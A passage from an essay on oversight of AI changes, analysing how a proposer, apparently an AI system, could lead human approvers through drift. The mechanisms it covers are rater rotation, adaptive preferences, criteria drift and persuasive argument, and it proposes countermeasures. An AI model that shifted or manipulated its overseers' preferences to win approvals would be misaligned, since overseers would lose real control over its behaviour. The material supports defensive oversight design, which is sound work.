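Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) are much more pessimistic. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, they prove that with three or more raters, the probability of a majority cycle approaches one as the number of possible answers grows. Their proof assumes that the raters' rankings are partly random and all come from the same distribution. The designers compared only four images and the voters at most nine parties, so neither result contradicts the theorem. The theorem applies more closely to a proposer who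 can word a change in thousands of ways, provided the raters' rankings vary as freely as the proof assumes.

Liu and colleagues also prove that a reward model can represent majority preferences exactly only if those preferences contain no cycles. They treat this as a limitation, but it is useful in a ratifier because a proposer can't lead the model through a cycle, even if the raters' pooled choices contain one. The model gives every answer a fixed score until it is retrained. However, its ranking may not match any rater's, and retraining it on a new pool has the same effect as putting someone else on duty.

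### Requiring everyone's consent

Requiring everyone on the rota to consent to every change prevents drift, as it does on a panel, but it causes the same gridlock. In the example, no version from 0 to 1 could change, and each person added to the rota makes agreement harder.

The rule must also cover people who have left. If Ana retires and Ben becomes the only ratifier, he can approve 1.9 without her. If Ben then leaves, a successor who gets Ana's veto could approve −1.8. An organisation could ask former holders to keep voting, but some will be unreachable, and a group that never loses a member eventually can't approve anything.

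### Scoring versions against a common standard

A written standard can replace the rota's different rankings with a single one if it settles every comparison and everyone reads it the same way. In practice, people read standards differently. In 2025 OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank answers according to the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time, and OpenAI acknowledged that different readings of its rules could produce different rankings. For the *CoVal* dataset, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had members of the public state the criteria behind their rankings of answers to contested prompts. The criteria helped predict other people's rankings and let a later rater see an earlier one's reasons.

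Another approach is to record a score for each version when it comes up for approval. A new version must then beat the recorded score of the version in force, whoever awarded it. Suppose Ana and Ben both deduct one point for each unit of distance from their ideal points. Ben has scored version 0 at −1. He scores version 1.9 at −0.9, so it passes. Ana then scores version −1.8 at −1.8. That is below the recorded −0.9, so it fails even though she prefers it to version 1.9. No chain of approvals that starts at version 0 can leave the range from −1 to 2, however often the doctors change places.

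Using recorded scores works only if a point means the same to every rater. When raters agree on the ranking but some score more generously, recorded scores can do harm. A generous rater may approve a worse version because a strict rater scored the old one, though the generous rater would have rejected it in a direct comparison. The total loss can't exceed the gap between the most and least generous raters' scores. If a generous rater scored the old version, a strict rater may find it almost impossible to replace it with a better one.

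Exam boards also replace their markers, and so have studied such gaps for decades. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the markers of a national English writing exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual markers weren't consistent from one year to the next, and past data became less useful as the group's membership changed. The group became more consistent when the same people stayed.

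Raters can also change within a single exam. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, examiners in clinical exams scored the same filmed performances 6.2% lower when they saw them late in the sequence. Scores didn't seem to depend on how good the preceding performance was, which is encouraging for scoring versions separately.

The results in *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, from the testing company Measurement Inc., are more reassuring. The company reports that markers became stricter on some essay traits and more lenient on others, but that the cumulative effect was less than one point on scales of 432 to 582 points. It found that maths marking was relatively stable.

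Training doesn't reliably reduce the differences between raters. *"On the same page"?* found no evidence that giving general practitioners feedback on their marking of medical students reduced the differences in severity between them. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001), markers did move towards the average while their team leaders were receiving feedback.

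These studies measure how much standards differ, but not how a proposer could exploit the differences. In an exam, a marker who is too generous with one script doesn't change the next script, and nobody chooses the scripts to exploit a particular marker. But in a chain of approvals, a mistake changes the version that everybody judges from then on. The small effects in exams therefore don't imply that the effects on a chain are small.

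### A fixed body to review the whole chain

The rota can keep making the daily decisions if one body, whose members don't change, regularly compares the latest version with the original. In the example, if Ana were the reviewer, she would reject all four versions that replaced 0, while Ben would reject all but 1.9. If both had to approve, none would pass.

A review is much weaker if the reviewers change and each version that passes becomes the new standard. Ben could pass 1.9 one year and Ana could pass −1.8 the next, which repeats the original chain more slowly. If the original version remains the standard, rotating reviewers do less damage, because Ben can pass only versions between 0 and 2 and Ana can't pass anything.

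Exam boards can use *trend scoring*, which Donoghue and Sgammato describe in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, to check whether markers' standards have changed. Markers later rescore a sample of answers from an earlier occasion. A review body could likewise repeat some of its old comparisons, including ones that ended in rejection, before judging a new version. This takes time and requires keeping the old versions testable.

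Every group's membership eventually changes, so it matters how many members leave at once. The study of English exam markers found that losing many experienced markers and taking on many newcomers made the group's marking less stable and harder to predict. Majority rule on a single issue gives another reason to replace members one at a time. If the members of a panel of nine are ordered by ideal point, replacing one of them can move the median no farther than the ideal point of the fourth or sixth member, while replacing five at once can move it anywhere.

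## Approvals that change what the ratifier wants

The proof fails if Ben replaces Ana, and it also fails if Ana stays but her preferences change. An approval can itself change them. Suppose Ana approves a gentler way of giving bad news and reads the new answers every day for six months. By then the old answers, which she used to call plain, strike her as brutal. Her ranking may be consistent on any given day, but it differs from the one she had when she approved the change.

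Economists have mostly avoided this problem by assuming that preferences are fixed. They judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, but the economy may also shape those preferences. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table, and asks how preferences would have to change for the measure to remain useful. His answer also shows when a proposer can lead a changing ratifier in a circle.

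### Getting used to each version

In von Weizsäcker's terms, the preferences *induced* by an option are the ones a person settles into when that option stays in place. His options are baskets of goods, but they could equally be versions of an AI system. In his simplest model, a person's preferences in each period are those induced by the option they had in the period before.

An *improvement sequence* is a series of options in which the preferences induced by each option lead the person to prefer the next one. For a ratifier, this is a series of approvals with enough time between proposals to get used to each version.

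Preferences are *adaptive* if a person who is used to x and prefers y to x will still prefer y to x once they are used to y. In von Weizsäcker's example, a person living in Berlin who would rather live in Paris prefers Paris all the more after moving there. A fixed ranking is also adaptive, because it doesn't change with what the person is used to.

One might expect a person who never regrets a step to be safe from cycles. Von Weizsäcker gives a counterexample with three options:

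| Used to | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

Each row is a complete and transitive ranking. The person approves B when used to A, C when used to B, and A when used to C, so the approvals form a cycle. The preferences are also adaptive, because after every move the person still prefers the new option to the one they just left.

These are the rankings of three voters in a majority cycle, held by one person at different times. If each ranking had a vote, every move would pass two to one. The rankings the person holds just before and just after the move would both favour it, and the third would oppose it. For example, someone used to C would refuse to exchange A for B.

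A start-to-end comparison works in this example. After two approvals the ratifier has C, but they preferred A to C when they were used to A, and they still do now that they are used to C.

### When adaptive preferences prevent a cycle

Von Weizsäcker proves that adaptive preferences do rule out cycles under three further assumptions:

- *Continuity*: a strict preference survives any small enough change in the options or in the person's tastes.
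- *Non-satiation*: more of every good is always better.
- *Regularity*: take all the options that a person values exactly as much as x, and draw them as a curve. If the person's tastes change, the new curve through x either coincides with the old one or meets it only at x.

The proof covers his simplest model, which has two goods. With more goods, regularity must hold on every plane through the space of options, and he needs an extra condition. If an improvement sequence leads from x to z by way of y, some improvement sequence from x to z must have its middle step directly between them. Three isolated options, like those in the table, have nothing between them.

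Conversely, if no improvement sequence is circular, and what a person ends up buying on a given budget doesn't depend on what they were used to at first, then their preferences must be adaptive. Some function V, which doesn't depend on the person's history, then ranks all the options, and an improvement sequence leads from x to y if and only if V(y) is greater than V(x). Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, sums up the two results as "improvement sequences are free of cycles if and only if preferences are adaptive", but the "if" needs the extra assumptions.

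Those assumptions may not hold for a ratifier. Non-satiation is reasonable for accuracy and kindness, where a higher score is better, but it fails for bluntness and detail, because an answer can have too much of either. The following example shows why this matters. It is derived from the definitions and is not a published result. Suppose the first coordinate is bluntness, the second is detail, and (0, 0) is average on both. A ratifier used to blunt answers wants more detailed ones. Once used to detailed answers, they want gentler ones. Gentle answers then lead them to want shorter ones, and short answers lead them to want blunter ones again. A ratifier used to (a, b) has their ideal point at (a − 2b, b + 2a) and prefers whichever version is nearer to it.

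| Version in force | Ideal point | Distance to version in force | Proposal | Distance to proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), blunt | (1, 2) | 2 | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| (0, 1), detailed | (−2, 1) | 2 | (−1, 0) | 1.41 |
| (−1, 0), gentle | (−1, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) | 1.41 |
| (0, −1), brief | (2, −1) | 2 | (1, 0) | 1.41 |

Four approvals bring the ratifier back to blunt answers. After each one, the new version is 2 away from their latest ideal point and the previous version is 3.16 away, so they don't want to go back. This ratifier would never want to reverse a move they had approved, anywhere on the plane, so their preferences are adaptive. Their preferences are also continuous, but they violate the other two assumptions, because the ratifier always has a favourite point and the curves of equally good versions are circles, which usually cross twice. The proposer can also spiral outwards. From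 (1, 0), this ratifier would approve (1, 3.9), which is four times as far from average.

### A proof for people who are happiest with what they know

Von Weizsäcker also gives a much shorter proof, which works for any set of options if we can measure satisfaction on a single scale. Let U(x; y) be the satisfaction that a person used to y gets from x. Suppose nobody enjoys an option more than someone who is used to it, so that U(x; x) is at least as large as U(x; y) for every y. Then in any improvement sequence x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on,

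U(x₀; x₀) < U(x₁; x₀) ≤ U(x₁; x₁) < U(x₂; x₁) ≤ U(x₂; x₂) …

Each strict inequality represents an approval, and each weak one represents the person getting used to what they approved. The person's satisfaction once settled rises with every approval, so the sequence can never return to its starting point. No such scale can fit the table with A, B and C, because a full cycle of approvals would make U(A; A) greater than itself.

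The proof compares one person's satisfaction at different times, when their tastes differ. We can't infer this comparison from the person's choices. If we add 100 to every score they give when used to B, they still make the same choices, but they now count as much happier than when used to A. Von Weizsäcker offers this version as an aid to intuition, and his main theorems use only what people would choose.

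### People who tire of what they have

Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, calls the opposite kind of person "anti-adaptive". They think less of an option the more they have of it, and value change for its own sake. Two options are enough for a cycle, because someone used to A wants B and, once used to B, wants A again.

If a ratifier tires of whatever is in force, a proposer can make them worse off with every approval. Suppose the ratifier scores two styles of answer at 10 each, but whichever style is in force comes to feel one point worse. The proposer offers the other style in a version worth 9.1, which passes because the current version now feels like 9. Once the ratifier has tired of the new version too, it feels like 8.1, and the proposer offers the first style again in a version worth 8.2. Each approval lowers the quality by 0.9.

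Comparing the latest version with the original stops this at once, because the original is no longer in use and the ratifier sees it fresh, at its full 10 points. The test is even too strict for such a ratifier, who would reject a real improvement worth 10.5 points because it feels like 9.5 after some months of use.

In his 2014 article, von Weizsäcker argues that institutions couldn't be stable unless preferences were adaptive. The economist Christoph Vanberg replies in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty* that showing people aren't anti-adaptive doesn't prove they are adaptive, because another account of behaviour might explain the same stability. He also doubts that people's behaviour is as predictable as the argument requires, though he accepts that adaptive preferences capture a good deal of human psychology, such as people's liking for the food they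 grew up with. A ratifier might well get used to gentle answers and still tire of a particular phrase.

### Drift without a cycle

A ratifier can drift even when cycles are ruled out. Suppose versions lie on a line and a person who is used to version x always likes version x + 1 best. They approve a move from 0 to 1, get used to 1, then approve a move to 2, and after ten approvals they are at 10. Every move they accept goes upward, so they can never return to an earlier version, and they never regret a step. In von Weizsäcker's terms, V(x) = x.

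But the person used to 0 would have refused 10, because their ideal point was 1. How they compare the two ends depends on where they are when someone asks:

| Used to | Ideal point | Distance to 0 | Distance to 10 | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | neither |
| 6 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 10 |

Comparing the version in force with the original does not catch this kind of drift, though it catches many others. The ratifier prefers the version in force every time, because it is always at distance 1 from their ideal point and the original is farther away. They notice every step and can see how far they have come, but they no longer mind.

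The ratifier is also no closer to what they want, since they were 1 short of their ideal point at 0 and are still 1 short of it at 10.

The approved version can drift only as fast as the ratifier's tastes change. Suppose that each month, what the ratifier is used to moves halfway toward the version in force. This is a simple form of von Weizsäcker's more realistic model, in which preferences move continuously. A proposer who always offers the ratifier's current favourite gets 1 approved immediately. More proposals that afternoon change nothing, because the ratifier is still used to 0 and already has the version they like best. The favourite is 1.5 after a month and 2 after two, and the version reaches 10 after 18 months. Limiting the number of proposals per week would therefore not slow this proposer down.

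### Whose verdict should count

To call the change "drift" is to judge it from the standpoint of the earlier self, who would have refused the destination. Von Weizsäcker sides with the later self. If someone used to 0 prefers 0 and someone used to 10 prefers 10, he sees no way to compare the two verdicts directly, but he also doesn't want to tell everybody to stay where they are. So he asks whether a series of improvements leads from one option to the other, and whether any leads back. Here one leads from 0 to 10 and none leads from 10 to 0, so in his sense 10 is better.

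Von Weizsäcker's justification is the *improvement axiom*. He assumes that people prefer an improvement sequence to staying at its starting point, even when they know their tastes will change along the way, provided they expect the sequence not to go in a circle. He considers this a weak assumption. He prefers it to some economists' approach of ranking whole sets of preferences against each other, because he thinks such a ranking would bring back fixed preferences in another form.

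The axiom isn't weak for the person at 0. If they can foresee all ten approvals and judge the destination by what they want now, they should refuse the first step, because 0 is 1 away from their current ideal point and 10 is 9 away. The axiom assumes they go ahead anyway. Vanberg finds this plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano but much less so for someone starting to drink or smoke, whose preferences also adapt at every step.

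Vanberg also notices that the argument jumps from an axiom about which path people prefer to be on to a conclusion about which end point is better. If the end point really were better, he argues, an adviser could recommend forcing it on people who would refuse it now, as a parent makes a child practise. He contrasts this with the view that people should be free to choose, whatever is truly good for them. On that view, nobody needs a ranking of the options that covers both selves.

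Von Weizsäcker's idea of freedom is close to the second view. He compares a free choice to a ballot, which counts regardless of what caused the voter to cast it. But a proposer who selects changes for their effect on the ratifier is one of those causes. If the later verdict is decisive, any outcome the ratifier can learn to like will justify the steps that led to it. This seems to me the best reason to give the earlier self a say, since the proposer did not shape that self.

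The earlier self can also be wrong. Someone who has never worked with frightened patients may learn from a year of gentler answers that they had misjudged what patients need. Always siding with the earlier self would ignore what they learned.

### Eight ways to choose

Computer scientists faced the same dilemma when they asked what an AI system should aim for if it can change its users. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Bob scores the first theory at −100 and each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the total of the scores he gives at the time will make him a conspiracy theorist if it plans more than two steps ahead.

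Carroll and colleagues point out that one could keep these numbers and tell a different story in which the influence seems welcome. Nothing in the structure of the preferences settles which self is right. They compare eight possible rules, six of which are these:

| Whose preferences judge the outcome | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores everyone they were before |
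| The person at the start | Can keep them from ever changing their mind |
| The person they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them do better than that |
| One self, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose |
| Every self they could become, all in agreement | May forbid everything |

Favoring a person's initial preferences over later ones doesn't even guarantee that those preferences stay the same. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet, and an assistant serving that wish encourages him to become one. But the example assumes that anyone who lives as a poet comes to hate it, so Derek ends up miserable even though the assistant did what he first wanted.

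The last rule in the table, the most cautious, allows a change only if every possible self finds it at least as good as leaving things alone. Applied to a ratifier, this rule requires unanimity among selves, which leads to the usual gridlock. In the example with A, B and C, every change has an opponent, so A stays in force. The rule does allow some changes for the person who always wants one more. Every possible self accepts replacing 0 with anything up to 2, but the self at 0 objects to anything higher.

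Later work focuses on limiting how far anyone may change a person's preferences, rather than on deciding which version of the person is the right one. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat alignment as controlling how a system shapes people's preferences over time, with limits on the shift at each step and on the cumulative shift. For the ratifier on the line, only the cumulative limit would help, because no single step changes their wishes by more than 1. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from a single user to populations, whose members also influence one another.

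### Whether choosing changes what people like

Psychologists have long reported that people typically rate an option higher after choosing it and rate the one they turned down lower. In the usual experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again.

Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that ratings can move apart after a choice without any change in preferences. Suppose someone's true liking for two posters is 6 and 4, but they imprecisely rate both at 5. Asked to choose, they take the one they like more, which reveals a preference the first ratings missed. If their second ratings are accurate, the posters score 6 and 4. The gap has grown from 0 to 2, although the person's liking for each poster hasn't changed.

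Researchers then designed experiments that avoid this error, for example by adding a comparison group that rates everything twice before choosing. In a 2021 meta-analysis of such experiments, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman still found that choosing changes preferences. So the effect seems to be real, but we can't tell from the older experiments how large it is.

According to Kanwal and Tran, approving an option most often changes people's preferences when those preferences are weak or uncertain to begin with. This puts a ratifier at risk when a proposer works in small steps, because the ratifier will mostly have no strong preference between the versions offered. Kanwal and Tran also cite research on sunk costs, which finds that people persist with a failing course of action because of what they have already put into it. A ratifier who has signed thirty approvals may persist for the same reason.

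Still, valuing what one has just approved is the adaptive pattern. It makes people less likely to undo a change, but it doesn't by itself make them want the next one. For that, they must keep wanting more than they have, like the person who always wanted one more.

### Standards that move while people judge

People's wishes can also change as they inspect a system's work. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024), nine programmers built automatic checks for a language model that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The programmers marked outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen turned their criteria into checks.

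Five of the nine changed their criteria as they went along, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. They added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted old ones to suit what the model was doing. Two first required every entity the model extracted to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often it broke this rule, both wanted to require only that most be proper nouns. Another participant wavered over hashtags and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

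Loosening a rule because the system keeps breaking it is what a proposer would hope for. It may also be sensible if the rule was too strict, and with nine participants and no later follow-up, the study can't distinguish giving in from learning. Insisting on consistency has a drawback too, as one participant sometimes marked an output as bad only to match earlier marks.

Shankar and colleagues suggest that future tools might adjust the criteria automatically as the user grades. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a scoring tool that follows the same idea, deriving its rules from the outputs users have looked at. This makes sense for someone who is still finding out what they want, but it would be risky for a ratifier, because a proposer who changed what the ratifier wants would also change the standard.

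Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) tested for such shifts directly in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. They had 63 researchers score seven research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas came from an AI system. The seventh, taken from a published paper, was the same both times, and nobody told the researchers it would return. Its score rose by an average of 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, but the rise wasn't statistically significant. Individual scores varied so much that only a change of more than 4.4 points in one person's score would have been clear evidence that they saw the idea differently. The importance researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities didn't change significantly either.

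Despite the title, this looks more like inconsistency than drift. But Zhang, Wang and Chen found a useful check, which was to have an unchanged idea scored in both rounds. After they tuned the AI system to the first round of scores, its ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second, but the unchanged idea gained even more, so the increase doesn't show that the system improved. A ratifier could use the same check, a hidden form of the exam boards' trend scoring, by having someone occasionally slip an old version in among the new proposals.

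### When the proposer argues its case

So far the proposer has only chosen what to offer, but an AI system can also explain why the ratifier should accept. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems moved them by about 14 points on average, compared with about 8 for elite debaters who had chosen the issues and prepared for eight hours. Of the people who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

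The AI systems' advantage came from volume. They wrote nearly 300 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held them to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether listeners suspected lying was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were false.

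When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An approval stays in force after the effect of the argument for it fades, so this decline is less reassuring here than it might be in an election. Suppose a ratifier leans 10 points against a change, and a conversation moves them 12.9 points in its favour, so they approve it. Ten months later they lean about 8 points against it, but the change is now the starting point for the next proposal, and they may have got used to it.

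Slow, hidden persuasion seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, it covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

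Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also finds no evidence that the persuasive power measured in studies has carried over to the real world. This reasoning doesn't apply to ratifiers, because reading the proposer's case is their job. They are in the position of the people who had the open conversation.

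Knowing the proposer's aim may help a ratifier resist persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this on 60 British policy issues where AI persuasion was known to work. Showing people a chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions weakened its effect on every issue, by at least 2 points. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and their belief in conspiracy theories still fell by 9 points. The estimate of the warning's effect was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one, and the warning revealed less than the other study's did. The arguments against the conspiracy theories may also have been good, leaving people little reason to resist them.

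*Just the Facts* also tested an AI that was not told to persuade and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments. It reduced belief by nearly 12 points, about as much as the version told to persuade. A rule that proposers may inform but not advocate would therefore give a ratifier very little protection. Limiting the length of the proposer's case and having someone else check its claims look more promising.

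### Writing down the first verdict

If the ratifier's later judgement can't be trusted to catch the drift, they need to record their earlier judgement. Before the first approval, they can write down which versions they would accept in place of the original, and later approvals then count only within those limits. For a person who always wants one more, the limit is 2. They will be happy to reach it, but will soon want 3 and resent the limit.

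Nobody can list every version a proposer might suggest, so most of the limits have to be general, such as "never hide that an illness is terminal". Someone must then decide what counts as hiding. If the ratifier decides this after thirty approvals, they may read "never" as "rarely", just as the programmers came to read "all" as "most". Worked examples are harder to reinterpret. The ratifier can mark a few dozen answers as acceptable or unacceptable at the start, keep the marks sealed, and mark the same answers again before each review.

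If the two sets of marks differ, the ratifier has either learned something or been led. The marks alone can't show which, but the difference is a reason to check. The ratifier can try to give reasons that would have convinced the person who made the first set. This will be easier for someone who has learned what frightened patients need, and can describe those patients, than for someone who has only got used to gentle answers.
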